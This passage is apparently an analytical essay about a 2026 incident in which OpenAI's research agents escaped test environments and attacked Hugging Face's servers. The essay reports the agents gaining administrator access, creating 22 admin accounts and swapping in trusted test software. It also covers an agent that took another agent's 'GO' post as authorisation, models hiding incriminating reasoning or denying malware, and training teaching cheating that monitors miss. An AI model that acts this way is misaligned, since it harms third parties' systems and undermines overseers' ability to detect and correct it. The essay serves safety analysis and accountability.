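OpenAI began training several research models in those months, including the one that later became the main attacker. In one of the training runs that produced it, only the serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common, while the overall rate stayed about level. After OpenAI's repairs wiped the board, agents running on this model built a new one by a different method, a day after hacking tests resumed. This is the best evidence that a habit from training carried over into a test, but it is not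 proof, because nobody has published a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the board.

Outsiders could run that comparison if they had access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI has locked the research model away. Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, argues in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, that researchers should be able to study it under much tighter security.

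OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, is evidence against the third premise. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that took part in the July attack.

| What the model did in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted service outside its assigned target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
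| Looked for a way around a restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra may have recognised the planted service as a test, and that its advantage shrinks to a factor of two or three in realistic work. That factor fits only the last row, since Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's without the written rules. But Astra scores zero only in the two tests that most resemble the July attack, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed that behaviour more thoroughly than its causes. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on such planted services. The post also cites an AISI test in which Astra took malicious actions in up to 12% of cases when it was unclear whether it was allowed to use the internet.

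It is unclear whether Astra trained while the message board was active. If it did, its results suggest that later training can undo much of the damage. If it did not, we can learn little from its results about the models that did.

A habit can also reach later models indirectly, for instance when a lab trains one model on another's output. OpenAI evidently took this seriously, since it also stopped work on models derived from the research model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, four days after it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that accounts of such attacks could end up in future models' training data. Anderson expects no large effect from this one incident, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the habit from one generation of models to the next.

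The argument is therefore strong for a single training run, and plausible but unproven for later models. How the lab responds also matters. Suppose agents cheat 1,000 times in training and a monitor catches 900 of the attempts. If the lab discards those 900 and trains on the rest, the other 100 are still rewarded, and the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Cotra would rather remove the tasks that reward cheating.

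### A lab that doesn't notice can't limit the damage

In July, agents went from their first foothold on Hugging Face's servers to administrator access in less than 13 hours. OpenAI took about nine days from that foothold to work out that the agents were probably its own. If the agents had set out to delete Hugging Face's data, OpenAI could not have stopped them, because it didn't know about the attack. The mild outcome is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had the risk under control.

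Some of the near misses happened inside OpenAI. In one that began on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted piece of test software in the package store with its own version. OpenAI's systems could have fetched and run the replacement automatically, but the company found no sign that they did. On 19 July, agents created connections that may have opened part of OpenAI's internal research systems to traffic from the internet. During the cleanup, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves.

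OpenAI could object that the outcome wasn't luck. It had trained these models, and some of them showed restraint. One agent refused to use a key that could have deleted servers, and others left the message board because they considered the attack unethical. Hugging Face's defenders also did the job they were there to do.

The agents' restraint was real but easy to overcome. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. Hugging Face's defenders deserve credit for what they stopped, but the next victim may not have defenders.

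So the argument holds, although "luck" is a slightly misleading word. OpenAI depended on other people's security and on its model's restraint, which OpenAI had not tested. Google likewise depended on Gemini to stop by itself, because the company didn't learn of the break-ins for about two months.

### Cotra's warning

Cotra thinks the attack on Hugging Face "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for a loss of control over AI. The agents were skilled enough to carry out a long, complicated attack but seemed uninterested in hiding it from people. She expects later agents to pay more attention to humans, for instance because labs will include more human judgement in their training. They might also attack only the lab's own systems, taking computing power or tampering with the training data of future models. In that case no outside company would raise the alarm. If the agents had also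 altered the logs, even a good investigation might not establish what happened.

This prediction is hard to test because a lack of clear warnings over the next few years could mean either that the agents had learned to hide, as predicted, or that the labs had solved the problem. More warnings have also appeared since July, including the cases on DseWiki and the Medicare portal, although those cases began before the attack on Hugging Face.

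Other evidence suggests that she is right about the direction. In AISI's tests two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Mythos 5 denied to other people that its code was malware. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. Investigators could therefore learn less from Astra's reasoning if it carried out an attack. This doesn't mean that it is hiding one, since it also misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests.

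A lab can act on this warning without knowing whether a clearer one will come, since a clearer one might well come with much greater damage. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says models are reaching a level that could allow "real loss of control". If OpenAI believes this, it can't consistently treat the attack as minor just because Hugging Face recovered.

### Do tolerated violations become normal?

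The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one booster rocket, past rubber seals that had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA and the manufacturer gradually came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk.

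In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed their procedures, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. But their idea of acceptable damage had shifted over the years. She called this the "normalization of deviance", in which a group departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

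This argument implies that each escape at a lab without serious consequences makes the next one look less alarming. At OpenAI, a team saw an agent go online without permission in May, and on-call staff let a flagged run continue in June. Both times the company carried on and no disaster followed, at least at first. Vaughan also described how large organisations scatter information, so nobody sees what a warning means. That fits OpenAI well, because the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board.

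The comparison is weak in other ways. NASA's engineers discussed the seals repeatedly and formally accepted the damage in reviews before flights. OpenAI's warnings came within six weeks, apparently to different people, and there is no public record of anyone deciding that unauthorised internet access was acceptable. If those people never heard about earlier violations, they couldn't have got used to them. NASA also kept flying, whereas OpenAI made repairs after the outage and tightened its rules after 19 July.

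Vaughan's idea fits AISI better. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models, and it kept the arrangement as the models improved. The idea may also fit how labs regard cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem found in all current frontier models, and says most of the cheating it sees is looking up answers. Staff who see that every day might view an agent looking for a way onto the internet as more of the same. This is only a guess about the on-call staff in June, because OpenAI hasn't published their reasons.

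OpenAI's wording leaves open what standard those staff should have met. In its summary of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote "could have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* considers this difference important, and it is, because a company that writes "should" admits that it fell short of a standard, whereas "could" means only that a faster response was possible. Still, two documents with several contributors may differ by accident, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI believes.

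Normalization of deviance is a risk at OpenAI, but it hasn't yet been established as a cause of the attack. The company's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alarm offers a way to watch for it. If staff dismissed more alarms of the same kind each month, and the monitor hadn't become less accurate, their standards would be slipping.

### Can labs be trusted with stronger systems?

Labs ask the public to accept that they will build much more capable models and keep them under control. Some of the best evidence of whether they can is how well they control their current models, and in 2026 their agents repeatedly escaped their test environments. After the July investigation, Axios concluded that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside those environments.

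How much an escape like July's should lower trust in a lab depends on how often a competent lab would have one. Suppose an official is 80% confident that a lab is competent to contain its models. The official thinks a competent lab has a 20% chance of such an escape in a given year, and an incompetent one has an 80% chance. After one escape, the official's confidence should fall to 50%. If a competent lab's chance were 60% instead, confidence should fall only to 75%.

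One reason to choose the milder figure is that OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier, caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". These were impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. But the first two were ordinary features of OpenAI's tests. According to Cotra, ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. OpenAI hadn't planned for the messages, but its agents had been exchanging them since May.

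A better defence is that the tests ran without the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's products. In OpenAI's later experiments, these could nearly eliminate such attacks, which is a good reason not to assume that its products would behave like the agents in July. This is less reassuring about future models, because a lab will always have to test its newest and least understood model before it knows which protections the model needs.

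Failures at several labs make each one look less unusual, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. They don't help the industry's case, because either containing these agents is hard even for competent labs, or several leading labs were careless. In both cases, a lab that wants to build stronger agents should have to show that it can contain them.

### What if poor security was the only cause?

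Suppose the models had no bad tendencies at all, and every attack came from faulty tests. Most of these arguments would survive.

| Reason to take the attacks seriously | If only poor security was to blame |
|---|---|
| Owners never accepted the risk | Holds in full, since the cause makes no difference to them |
| Training rewards further attacks | Mostly fails, because it depends on models learning a bad habit |
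| The lab couldn't have limited worse harm | Holds, though worse harm would more likely come from a mistake, or from criminals using what the agents left open |
| This may be the clearest warning | Mostly fails, because it depends on future agents hiding what they do |
| Tolerated violations become normal | Holds as far as it did before, since it concerns the staff |
| Labs haven't earned trust with stronger systems | Holds, and is arguably more embarrassing, since the labs would have failed at something they know how to do |

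The evidence suggests that the models did contribute, so the arguments about training and warnings still count. But even someone who rejects all talk of misalignment has enough reason to call the attacks serious.

### Realistic tests, repairs and careless rivals

Defenders need realistic tests. Cotra saw pressure to stop them after the attack and thinks stopping would be a mistake. But testers can run realistic tests without using strangers' computers. OpenAI's planted service lets them see whether a model will attack something outside its task without putting anyone at risk. AISI has since built a simulation, with no connection to the real network, of the kind of attack its agents attempted on GitHub. Such tests lose some realism, since a model may notice that the target is fake. If a test needs the live internet, testers can ask the owners of particular systems for permission.

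The attacks also led to repairs and unusual openness. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which directly addresses one of the causes. It published far more than the law required, but its openness had limits. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the online version of the findings by METR and Redwood, complained that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

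Good repairs don't make the original failure less serious. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and explained that, as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow" (quoted by Constellation Research). Much of that effort would have been wasted if the attack had been trivial.

The last objection is that if careful labs hold back, careless ones will take the lead. OpenAI expects that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July. The objection is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one company, but a weak one against checking whether a test machine is online, having someone watch the agents, or stopping a run after an alarm. These precautions take far less time than a pause, and a lab that skips them to stay ahead of careless rivals is being careless too.
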